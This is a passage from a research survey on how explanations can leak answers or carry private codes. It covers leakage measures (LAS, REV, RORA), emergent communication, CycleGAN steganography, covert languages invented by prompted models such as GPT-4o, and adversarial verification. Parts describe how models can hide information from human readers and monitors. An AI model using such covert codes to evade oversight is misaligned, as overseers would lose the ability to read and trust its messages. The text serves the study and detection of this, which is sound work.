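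| Source of explanations | SNLI: simulator accuracy | SNLI: LAS | CommonsenseQA: simulator accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| One model, explains from input alone | 93.7% | −15.8 | 81.1% | −7.1 |
| One model, explains its answer | 99.97% | 4.3 | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Separate explainer, input alone | 93.9% | 0.6 | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| Separate explainer, one per answer | 99.8% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 10.3 |

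On CommonsenseQA, the single model that explains its own answer had the highest simulator accuracy, above that of people, but a negative LAS. Its explanations mostly helped by giving the answer away.

Hase and colleagues conclude that the explainer that writes one explanation per answer roughly matches people. The SNLI evidence for this is shaky because the explainer's score has a margin of error of 4.5 points, and even the human explanations scored −1.1 when RoBERTa replaced T5 as the simulator.

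Three of the researchers also acted as the simulator on 600 cases. Their judgements of which explanations leaked correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but how much the explanations helped them correlated only weakly with how much they helped T5 (0.29). Crowdworkers rated the explanations for quality, and their ratings bore little relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer, so asking people which explanations they like doesn't avoid the leakage problem.

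### Training explanations to help the simulator

Hase and colleagues then trained the explaining model and the simulator together. One version used reinforcement learning, with this reward for each explanation:

reward = α × p(answer | input, explanation) − (1 − α) × p(answer | explanation)

The first term rewards explanations that help the simulator, and the second penalises those that reveal the answer even without the input. The model also kept learning to imitate human explanations, which discourages gibberish.

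With α = 0.8, the value they used, the penalty is mild. An explanation that states the answer outright earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose the simulator gives the answer a probability of 0.7 from the input alone and one third with neither input nor explanation. An empty explanation then earns 0.56 − 0.07 = 0.49, so the model does better by stating the answer.

The results were modest. A second version, which passed approximate gradients from the simulator to the explainer, reduced the share of leaking explanations on CommonsenseQA from 85.6% to 75.2% for the model that explains its own answer. LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1, but this could be chance. Only one of that version's four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1 on SNLI. That score is still negative, which means the explanations made the simulator less accurate after adjusting for leakage. The reinforcement-learning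 version trained unstably, and Hase and colleagues advise caution about its results.

The penalty also can't detect a code that requires the input. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and half of the yes questions and half of the no questions mention a person. The explainer writes "clearly" when the answer is yes and the question mentions a person, or when the answer is no and the question doesn't. The word on its own reveals nothing about the answer, but a simulator that has learned the rule can always work out the answer from the question and whether the word appears. These explanations would earn a nearly perfect reward.

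Hase and colleagues did not report such a code, but LAS would probably not expose one, because each simulator trains on the explanations it scores. People were better at predicting people's answers from their explanations, and T5 was better at predicting models' answers, with an average difference of 12.8 points. Hase and colleagues also warn that training against a simulator may widen this gap.

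### Measuring what an explanation adds

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare an explanation with a deliberately empty one. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." It merely joins the question and the answer. One model learns to predict the answer from this sentence, and another from the sentence plus the real explanation. The score is

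REV = log p(answer | explanation, empty sentence) − log p(answer | empty sentence)

If the explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.4 to 0.8, REV is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If it only repeats the empty sentence, REV should be about zero.

Chen and colleagues train both models on human explanations, so REV's reader doesn't adapt to the explainer under test. This makes REV a better guard against private codes than LAS. When they added noise to a model's input and its explanations got worse, LAS also changed less than REV. They suspect the LAS simulator had overfitted to the bad explanations.

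On ECQA, a set of more careful explanations for CommonsenseQA, REV scored human explanations 0.79 and model explanations written for the correct answer 0.78. Answer-first explanations scored 0.58 and explain-first ones 0.56. Crowdworkers who judged 230 of the questions ranked the four types in the same order, but LAS reversed the last two. LAS also gave high scores to the empty sentences.

On *e-SNLI*, REV was only 0.08 for human explanations and below 0.01 for generated ones. Chen and colleagues attribute these low scores to the templates, which add no reasoning, but the measure itself may be partly responsible. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that REV breaks down if the empty sentence already determines the answer, because an explanation has nothing left to add. For inference tasks, the empty sentence is a paraphrase of "premise implies hypothesis" or its equivalent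 for another label, so it probably does determine the answer. Jiang and colleagues also found that restating the question scored 0.436 on REV, higher than any of the human explanations they tested.

Their own measure tries to make the reader ignore leaking words:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Words that strongly affect its predictions across the dataset count as leaking. The idea is that a small model can learn shortcuts but not reasoning.
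2. A text generator rewrites those words once for each possible answer, so "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False" while the correct answer stays the same.
3. A larger model learns to predict the answer from the question and the explanation, with a penalty if it relies on anything that works in one set of rewrites but not in another.

RORA is the average log-probability this model gives the correct answer, minus the average for a model that doesn't see the explanation. Deleting the leaking words wouldn't work as well, because the gaps can reveal what was deleted. In English, a gap before the main verb often means that "not" was there.

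Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. For a question about Chuck Norris riding a horse, the facts include that people can ride horses. The researchers either added the answer to the facts or replaced the facts with it. A good measure should give similar scores in the first two columns below and much lower scores in the last two.

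| Measure | Facts | Facts and answer | Question restated with answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without leakage control | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty. On ECQA, where it could be computed, the flaw in the leaking group caused LAS to score the bare answer higher (0.51) than the human explanations (0.37).

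RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as crowdworkers did. For individual explanations, its correlation with human scores was only 0.36, but REV's was 0.05. RORA measures how informative an explanation is, whether or not the explanation is true. It needs tuning, because if the penalty in the third step is too strong, the model ignores everything and all scores fall towards zero.

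RORA's main weakness for jointly trained systems is that it removes only the leaks a small model can find. It works for a sentence like "The answer is True", but it would miss the "clearly" code because the small model isn't given the question. The larger model, which is given the question and trains on the explanations, could then learn the code and reward it.

### Should a good explanation give the answer away?

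A good explanation of why a conclusion holds should let the listener tell what the conclusion is, so one could object that all these measures penalise explanations for being good. Hase and colleagues accept this, and say that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. Most of the human explanations in their data leak the label, and many of them are good.

An explanation should make the answer predictable by showing how it follows from the input, not by stating the label. For example, *e-SNLI* includes the explanation "A woman is a person". If the premise is "A woman is in the park", this explains both why "A person is in the park" is an entailment and why "There is no person in the park" is a contradiction, so a reader has to apply it to the premise and hypothesis to get the label. "The answer is entailment" gives the label without that step, and it would be wrong for the second pair.

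This suggests testing explanations on a different input from the one they were written for. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) describes such a test, in which an observer reads a model's explanation for one input and predicts the model's output for a changed input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) adds a control for leakage. The predictor receives the original question and the model's original answer in both conditions, but the explanation in only one. An explanation that only repeats the original answer therefore gives the predictor no new information.

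### Rewarding language models for being predictable

Today's simulators are usually large language models, which can often do the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had such simulators predict a text classifier's outputs, using equal numbers of cases where the classifier was right and wrong. On several datasets, the simulators scored above 70% when given only the class names. Predicting the output in every case the classifier got right would yield only 50%, so the simulators must also have predicted at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions little.

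Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that only names the class, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". It beat every real concept-based method they tested, although it contains nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including a baseline like this whenever researchers hide the class names.

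Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train language models so that the reasoning they write before answering helps a simulator predict their answers to changed inputs. In one setting, they add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion about the answer. The simulator, a separate language model, reads the reasoning and predicts what the original model would answer without the cue. Training rewards reasoning that leads to a correct prediction, whether or not the original model followed the cue. When the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to be more open about the cue's influence.

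They use two controls. A second simulator receives the original answer but not the reasoning, and training gives extra weight to cases where the reasoning changes whether the prediction is right. For more general changes, such as asking about a different mineral, they keep only questions on which the simulator and the model disagree about the correct answer, so the simulator can't succeed by solving the question on its own.

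The gains were large with cues. On SNLI questions, the simulator went from catching 12% of cue-influenced answers to catching 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The answer-only simulator did not improve, so the reasoning must have become more informative. In one example, a model asked about eating a husband's doughnut wrote that it would normally judge this unacceptable but would defer to the user's view.

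With general changes, accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, the answer-only simulator improved too, so the gain there came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training also barely helped with cues that argue against an answer, and skills learned with cues didn't transfer to general changes.

The simulator in this method doesn't learn during training, so the two models can't develop a private code together. The trained model could still learn phrases that happen to sway that particular simulator, so it would be better to test the explanations on a person or on a simulator that wasn't used in training.

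In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) control leakage by separating the explanation from the behaviour. They ask a model for the rule it follows on a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and separately give it a specific request from that category. The model writes the rule without seeing its response, so it can't just restate what it did. Training then rewards rules that fit the responses. The model itself judges the fit, playing several jurors with different ethical views.

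A model that judges its own rules might interpret them in a way that nobody else would. Pres and colleagues therefore tested the rules on a separate auditor model, and its accuracy in predicting refusals rose from 36% to 92%. This is good evidence that the rules have a meaning other readers can use. Their method can also work in reverse, by changing the model's behaviour to match its rules. Its behaviour and the rules then agree, but partly because the model has become easier to describe.

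*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that even without such training, language models' explanations of their own answers raised the accuracy of predictions about their behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five simulators of different strengths and found no such benefit for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Training the models to explain themselves improved the weak simulators' predictions but made the strong ones' worse. The trained models' accounts of what would change their behaviour were confident and specific but often wrong.

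## Agents that invent codes when trained to communicate

Explainers that highlight or write text use words that already have meaning. Researchers who study emergent communication instead give two neural networks meaningless symbols and a task that neither can solve alone, then study the language the networks develop. These experiments show how private codes form when no real evidence is mixed in with them.

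### Why success does not fix what a signal means

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic *signalling game* in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both earn the same reward, which depends on whether the action fits the state.

Suppose rain and sun are equally likely. The sender shows a red or a blue card, and the receiver picks up an umbrella or sunglasses. Both get 1 point if the item suits the weather and 0 if it doesn't. Their average scores are:

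| | Receiver takes the umbrella on red, sunglasses on blue | Receiver takes the umbrella on blue, sunglasses on red |
|---|---|---|
| Sender shows red for rain, blue for sun | 1 | 0 |
| Sender shows blue for rain, red for sun | 0 | 1 |

The conventions "red means rain" and "blue means rain" both give a perfect score if the two players agree on which to use. Each is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone brings the score down from 1 to 0. With ten states and ten signals, 10! = 3,628,800 conventions give the same perfect score.

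Which convention the players settle on depends on chance. If an untrained sender happens to show red on 55% of rainy days and 45% of sunny days, the receiver does best to take the umbrella when it sees red. The sender then does best to show red whenever it rains. If the percentages are reversed, the pair settles on the opposite meaning. In the same way, a chance link between full stops and praise grew into a code in the beer reviews. The players can also get stuck without communicating. If the sender always shows red and the receiver always takes the umbrella, their average score is 0.5, and neither can improve it by changing alone.

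Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this result for systems that score a message by how well a reader reconstructs the original from it. Let S be the sender, R the receiver and π any one-to-one relabelling of messages. If the sender applies π and the receiver undoes it, then

R(π⁻¹(π(S(x)))) = R(S(x))

for every input x, so the score stays the same. The score can't distinguish plain English from English in which "good" and "bad" have consistently swapped meanings. An outsider who takes the words at face value would be misled. To favour one convention over another, training needs something that treats the messages differently, such as a cost for some of them or a reader that already knows what they mean.

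The sender corresponds to the explainer and the receiver to the reader. A code that works is a complete success in Lewis's game, where signals mean nothing beforehand, but it can still be a failure for an explainer, whose words already have meanings and whose users want evidence. Lewis's sender also observes the state directly, whereas most explainers must work out the label from the input.

### A code for every object

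Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested whether two agents would develop a language people could interpret. One agent, A-bot, sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, such as a green dotted square. Each attribute has four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The other agent, Q-bot, doesn't see the object but has to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, Q-bot sends a symbol and A-bot replies with one. Each agent then earns 1 point if Q-bot gets both attributes right and loses 10 otherwise.

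The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. The last two columns show how often Q-bot got both attributes right.

| Q-bot's symbols | A-bot's symbols | A-bot remembers the first round | Training objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, A-bot had 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible pairs of replies for 64 objects. A-bot mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own code. For example, the code for a red filled triangle could be "14, 31" or "40, 1". Neither number in the pair stood for "red", so the agents had no code for a new combination of familiar attributes.

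A-bot had twelve symbols, as many as there were attribute values. Its two replies could therefore form 144 pairs, more than enough for the 16 possible answers to each task. Q-bot used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it needed. A-bot then assigned pairs of replies to the 16 answers, so its second symbol could not be interpreted without the first.

With four symbols, A-bot had exactly 16 possible pairs of replies. Without memory, it also couldn't tell which round it was in, so a symbol couldn't change meaning between rounds. The agents now developed a regular language in which Q-bot's "X" asked for the colour and A-bot's "1" in reply always meant blue. Q-bot's reuse of questions helps explain this. It asked "Y" both when it needed shape and colour and when it needed shape and style, so A-bot's reply had to work in both tasks. With no symbols to spare, A-bot could only report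 the shape.

An English speaker would need a dictionary to read even this language, but the dictionary would be short and would also work for new objects.

Kottur and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the memory at the same time, so their results can't show which mattered more. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, varied them separately. For single pairs of agents, removing A-bot's memory made no difference, which suggests that the small vocabulary accounted for most of the effect. They also criticise the original evaluation for ignoring the large variation between training runs. A code with one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled" could also score well on the original test, because the two words together identify a new red filled triangle. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues used a harder test that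 excludes from training every object with certain pairs of values, such as green and dotted.

### Symbols that also work on noise

Agents can also appear to name things when their symbols refer to something else. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied a game with photographs of 463 kinds of things, such as beavers and bayonets. The sender and the receiver get the same two pictures, each of a different kind of thing. Only the sender is told which one is the target. It sends one of 100 symbols, and the receiver, which gets the pictures in random order, has to pick the target.

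The agents succeeded 100% of the time on new photographs. Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image data with random numbers, and the same agents still succeeded 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Random numbers don't depict anything, so the symbols can't have meant "beaver" in that test.

This alone doesn't prove that the agents ignored beavers in photographs that contained them, but their internal representations of the photographs support that conclusion. The researchers measured how similar each pair of photographs was in each agent's representations. The sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with those of the vision network that supplied the image data. Two photographs of avocados were very similar in the original data (0.82) but dissimilar for the sender (−0.27). Photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone were almost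 unrelated in the original data (0.02) but nearly identical for the sender (0.94).

A simple code was enough because the agents only had to tell two pictures apart. That takes one bit, and almost any measurable difference between the pictures will do. For example, "7" could mean "the picture with the brighter corner". In noise tests, swapping which input was the target changed the sender's most likely symbol for more than 99% of the pairs, so the symbols seem to describe how one input differs from the other.

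An earlier version of the game tried to prevent this by giving the receiver different photographs of the same two kinds of things. Brightness in one corner is then a poor signal, because the receiver's photograph of a beaver may be darker. This helped only partly. Agents trained on this version represented photographs within a broad class, such as mammals or furniture, as similar to each other, but they still succeeded on noise 87% of the time. Training also became much harder, with only 19 of 100 runs leading to successful communication, compared with 96 of 100 when both agents had the same photographs.

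### A photograph hidden in a map

A private code can also sit inside a message that looks normal. CycleGAN is a system that translates between two kinds of images. In one common demonstration, a network F turns aerial photographs into street maps, and a second network G turns maps into photographs. The training data contain no matching pairs, so training relies on two requirements. The outputs must look realistic to networks that try to tell real images from generated ones, and each translation must be reversible. For a photograph x and a map y, the second requirement is to minimise

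‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The map is therefore a message from F to G, and G has to restore the photograph from it. An ordinary street map doesn't contain enough information for this. It leaves out details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many different photographs fit the same map.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that G restored such details anyway. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. That area looked solid grey in the generated map, yet the dots reappeared almost perfectly in the restored photograph. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern even in areas that had looked empty.

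They then damaged the map to find out where the information was. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, harmed the restored photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the restored photograph. Noise that varied gradually across the image did little harm. So most of the information was in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels rather than in the roads and buildings that a person would see.

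A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 brightness values, so changing each by one level or leaving it alone could encode about 24 kilobytes. The map still looks realistic, so the first requirement hardly limits the code. G also adapts to the code during training. Chu and colleagues could make G produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint pattern to almost any map, and the pattern they needed became fainter as training went on.

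They suggest adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, to hold the missing details openly. Training would then put less pressure on F to hide them in the picture, but the researchers didn't test this. Their results with noise and JPEG files suggest another constraint, damaging the map slightly during training. This would block the faintest patterns, though F and G might learn a sturdier code.

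### English that drifts between two translators

Agents that start with human language may not keep using it. When training rewards only the result, words can lose their ordinary meanings, which researchers call *language drift*. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* with two models, one that translates French into English and another that translates that English into German.

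Both models first learned ordinary translation from subtitled talks. The researchers then trained them together on image captions. The second model learned to produce the correct German caption from the first model's English. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to that German caption, so the reward never checked the English. Lee and colleagues also tried adding one or both of these terms to the reward:

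- A language model's log-probability for the English message, which favours fluent English.
- A score from an image-retrieval model for how well the message matches the picture that the caption describes. They call this *grounding*.

They compared the English and German with human captions using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping words and phrases.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
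| Before training on captions | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second model trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language model and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Most of the improvement in German came from adapting the second model alone. Adapting the first model too raised the German score by only 2 more points and lowered the English score by 15.

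The unconstrained English was often barely readable. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table". The message didn't mention a man, but the German translation did. In another run, "punk" came to mean "child", and the first model used it for 15 of the 35 captions whose English version contained "child". No training data linked the two words, so the models must have created this meaning together.

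The language model restores grammar but can't check meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of sending "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. A language model wouldn't penalize this sentence, because it is perfect English, but the image-retrieval model would, because it doesn't match the picture. Using both models worked best, and Lee and colleagues found no swapped words like "punk" in the resulting messages.

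However, the choice of language model mattered more than grounding in pictures. A language model trained on image captions raised the English score to 25.05 without grounding, compared with 23.65 for grounding combined with a language model trained on Wikipedia. Adding grounding to the caption-trained model raised the score to 26.24.

Both terms work because they come from models that don't adapt to the translators, much like the frozen reader in DAR. Researchers who train models to describe activations also use a penalty that keeps the descriptions close to English. Even with these constraints, two models could give a private meaning to the choice between "a man in a black jacket" and "a man wearing a black jacket", since both are fluent and match the same picture.

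In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the constraints improved the German as well as the English. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) presents a theorem that seems to contradict this. It implies that when language models are trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, limiting drift always lowers the expected reward. Both findings can probably be true, because a constraint may rule out the best code yet still help two small models that learn from limited data and would otherwise settle on a poor one.

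### Changing partners

Another remedy is to change who has to understand the code, since a code is useful only if both sides know it. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) trained 25 pairs of simulated agents independently, then swapped partners in all 600 possible ways. Agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with their own partner and 14.4% with a stranger. At least 77% of this gap remained after the two codes' symbols were matched as well as possible, so the pairs had probably done more than choose different symbols for the same meanings.

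Cogswell and colleagues trained five Q-bots and five A-bots on Kottur's game in random pairs. At regular intervals, they reset one agent of each kind to its untrained state. The reset agents had to learn from partners that already had a language, which favours languages that are quick to learn. On the harder test, accuracy on new combinations rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. Mixing partners without resets usually helped a little too. Whether the researchers reset the oldest agents, the worst ones or random ones made almost no difference.

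Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, gave one speaker 50 new listeners, one after another. They had found that languages with a regular structure are easier to teach, and replacing the listeners pushed the speaker towards such a language.

These results are encouraging for languages that must describe many objects, but less so for explanations of a yes/no label. A code like "the first word means negative" is about as easy to learn as any, so a new reader trained on the explainer's selections would learn it quickly, just as a retrained evaluator learns L2X's one-pixel code. Replacing readers should therefore remove complicated codes but leave the simplest ones.

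Limiting capacity has a similar weakness. It worked in Kottur's game because the regular language needed no more symbols than the irregular codes. In a beer review, the code is shorter than the evidence, so a tight limit removes the evidence first. Anchoring to human language is more promising for explanations because it acts on what the words mean, and it can be combined with new generations of agents. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports that agents drifted less when each generation learned from the previous one, starting from human language, than when the reward included a language model's score.

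### Codes between language models

Language models already share a human language with each other and with people. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would move away from it when prompted, without training. A sender model described one of ten images, and a receiver had to pick it out. The prompts asked the sender for ordinary English, a compact new language, or a covert one that an uninformed observer would not understand. In one covert message, GPT-4o described a light-blue flag with yellow ovals as "Plo Rond Cen".

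Fifteen people also played as receivers, using artificial flags and messages from GPT-4o. Neither the people nor the models they were compared with had the sender's dictionary. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Receiver | English | Compact | Covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% | 53% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% | 33% |
| People | 85% | 43% | 31% |

GPT-4o understood 98% of the covert messages when given the dictionary, so people missed most of what the code conveyed. The compact language is harder to judge because its messages were limited to one word, while English messages could have up to five. The shorter length may account for some of the drop from 85% to 43%.

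The most important result for testing explanations is that one copy of a model can often understand a covert language invented by another. A second copy of GPT-4o understood 71% of the sender's messages after inventing its own covert language for the same images, without access to the sender's. The effect was larger for Pixtral, a smaller model, on everyday photographs. A second copy that invented its own language scored 71%, almost the same as with the sender's dictionary, while a copy that took the messages for ordinary English scored 12%. The copies had never trained together, but they evidently invented similar codes. A reader from the same model family may therefore not be independent enough to reveal a code, even if it has never seen the explainer's outputs.

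*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) shows that training for short messages need not produce a private language. In its game, a speaker describes the same few pictures several times. People shorten such descriptions as they repeat the game, from something like "the patio on the eighth floor" to "the patio". The researchers sampled four descriptions at each turn, had a listener model guess the picture from each, and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest one that led to a correct guess.

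With human listeners and everyday photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game, while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. The messages probably stayed understandable for two reasons. Only the speaker was trained, so the listener model kept using the ordinary meanings of words. The human listeners also learned which picture was correct after every guess, so they could follow each abbreviation as it developed. Someone who joined at the end might find the messages harder to understand.

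Another approach is to check the vocabulary. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on the same events and certifying a term only if they apply it nearly the same way. The agents then reason only with certified terms, and repeated tests can detect when a meaning has drifted. The method cut disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%. But agreement between agents doesn't make a term clear to anyone else. The two translators would have passed such a test on "punk", so the test would also need to include a person or a model that had learned the word elsewhere.

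## Adding an opponent who argues for the wrong answer

A private code is useful only as long as nobody uses it to signal the wrong answer. An opponent that argues for the wrong label, like the attacker that Liu, Niu and colleagues added to the Lei design, can select a comma or a full stop from almost any review, but it will struggle to find "watery and stale" in a glowing one. The first explainer therefore does better by selecting words that the opponent can't find.

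### Evidence for and against each label

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, train a system to find evidence for every label, including the wrong ones. For a beer review, it selects some words that support "positive" and others that support "negative". Three networks play a game for each label. For "negative", they are:

- a factual explainer, which selects words from negative reviews
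- a counterfactual explainer, which selects words from positive reviews
- a discriminator, which receives only the selected words and estimates the probability that they came from the factual explainer

Both explainers earn more when the discriminator gives their selection a high probability. If the two labels are equally common, the best possible discriminator outputs

d(z) = f(z) / (f(z) + c(z))

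where f(z) and c(z) are how often the factual and counterfactual explainers produce the selection z.

Suppose 95% of negative reviews and 95% of positive reviews contain a comma. If the factual explainer always selects the comma, the counterfactual explainer can do the same, so d = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95) = 0.5 and selecting the comma gives the factual explainer no advantage. Suppose instead that "watery" occurs in 20% of negative reviews and 2% of positive ones. The counterfactual explainer can select it in at most 2% of positive reviews, so d can reach 0.20 / 0.22 ≈ 0.91.

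Chang and colleagues prove that the counterfactual explainer does best to copy the factual one as far as the texts allow:

c(word) = min{f(word), frequency of the word in positive reviews}

The factual explainer's best response is to select only words that are more common in negative reviews. A code in which a comma means negative and a full stop means positive therefore can't persist at equilibrium.

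The proof assumes that words occur independently once the label is known, and that the explainers select each word independently. Neither holds for real reviews, where "not" changes the meaning of "good". Copying also defeats many codes that the proof doesn't cover, such as "select the first word", because every review has a first word. Copying fails if the code uses a pattern that is rarer in the other class, or one that the opponent can't find.

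Chang and colleagues compared their system with the Lei design and with explainers trained to sway a fixed reader of full reviews. The systems selected about 20% of the words in Amazon reviews and 10% in beer reviews. The table shows F1 for words that support the correct label.

| Reviews | Lei design | Fixed reader | Class-wise game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 29.5 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Amazon electronics | 31.3 | 38.8 | 46.4 |
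| Beer appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer smell | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Beer palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |

The class-wise system also did best on all three aspects of hotel reviews. Chang and colleagues suggest that it failed on smell because the annotated passages often mix praise and complaints, while the system selects words with only one sentiment. Mixed passages probably also weaken the reward for selecting praise, because the opponent can copy that praise when negative reviews also praise the smell.

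People recruited online then guessed the sentiment from the selected words alone, and for beer and hotel reviews they also guessed the aspect. The class-wise system did best in almost every test. This is better evidence than F1 that the selections contain no private code, because these people had not learned how the explainer selects words.

The same people were also more easily misled by its selections for the wrong label. For a review that praised a beer's appearance, the system supported "negative" with "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels in the mouth rather than its appearance. On hotel cleanliness, the selections for the wrong label misled people about the sentiment 69% of the time, but often with words about something other than cleanliness.

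### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses an opponent to guarantee how informative the explanations are. The setup comes from interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier*. The verifier, Arthur, is the reader. Merlin selects part of the input, called a feature, to make Arthur name the correct class, while Morgana, the opponent, selects a feature to make him name the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them sent the feature, and he can answer "Don't know!".

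In the paper's illustration, pictures of boats and islands all contain sea and sky. Merlin could send sea for boats and sky for islands. But Morgana can send the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". Arthur therefore learns to answer "Don't know!" when he is sent either sea or sky, and Merlin has to send something that only one class contains, such as part of a boat.

Two quantities describe how well this works:

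- *Completeness*: in each class, Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's feature at least 1 − ε_c of the time.
- *Soundness*: in each class, Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class at most ε_s of the time.

Completeness alone guarantees little. L2X's one-pixel code for digits would score about 96% on it.

The guarantee concerns *precision*. Take a random input, let Merlin select a feature from it, and look up every input that contains this feature. Precision is the average share of those inputs that belong to the same class as the original. It ignores Merlin's reason for choosing the feature, so a code can't raise it. The bound is

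precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one. α is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's, measured on inputs that contain a feature Merlin could use. κ is the *asymmetric feature correlation*, which is large if a set of features is spread thinly over one class but concentrated in a few inputs of the other.

Suppose the classes are equally large (B = 1), Merlin fails 5% of the time (ε_c = 0.05) and Morgana succeeds 2% of the time (ε_s = 0.02). Let κ be 2 and α be 0.5, so Morgana finds convincing features half as often as Merlin. Then κε_s/α is 0.08, and

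precision ≥ 0.95 − 0.08 / 1.03 ≈ 0.872

On average, at least 87% of the inputs that share a selected feature also share its class, so the features carry at least 0.45 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class.

The bound rests on these assumptions:

- There are exactly two classes, and every input belongs to exactly one of them.
- Arthur judges each feature separately. If it received Merlin's and Morgana's features together, as in a debate, the pair could identify the input even though neither feature is informative.
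- The measured error rates hold for the data of interest. With 2,000 test inputs, the paper's correction for sampling error adds about 3.3 percentage points to each rate at 95% confidence, and biased test data would add more.
- Someone knows B, an upper limit for κ and a lower limit for α.

The bound doesn't require optimal players, an equilibrium, or independent features, so developers can apply it to a good version of the system from the middle of training. This is an advantage over Chang and colleagues' proof.

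### Where the guarantee runs out

κ and α are hard to determine for realistic data, and the guarantee depends heavily on both. Wäldchen and colleagues show why κ matters with 14 pictures. Class A has six pictures with one fish each and a seventh with six fruits. Class B has six pictures with one fruit each and a seventh with all six fish. Every individual fish and fruit appears once in each class, so none of them reveals anything about the class.

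Merlin can still send a fish for class A and a fruit for class B. Arthur then gets 12 of the 14 pictures right, and Morgana can exploit only the two crowded ones. Both error rates are 1/7, and κ is 6. The bound gives a precision of at least 36%, which is consistent with the true value of 50%. Wrongly assuming that κ is 1 would raise the bound to 71%. With more fish and fruits, both error rates approach zero while precision stays at 50%.

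The only proven limit on κ is the number of possible features in an input, which is too large to be useful when a feature can be any set of pixels. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) argues that finding features with a large κ is closely related to finding unusually dense groups of connections in a network, which is computationally hard. Merlin is therefore unlikely to find a complicated code of this kind, although the problem still has easy cases, such as the fish example.

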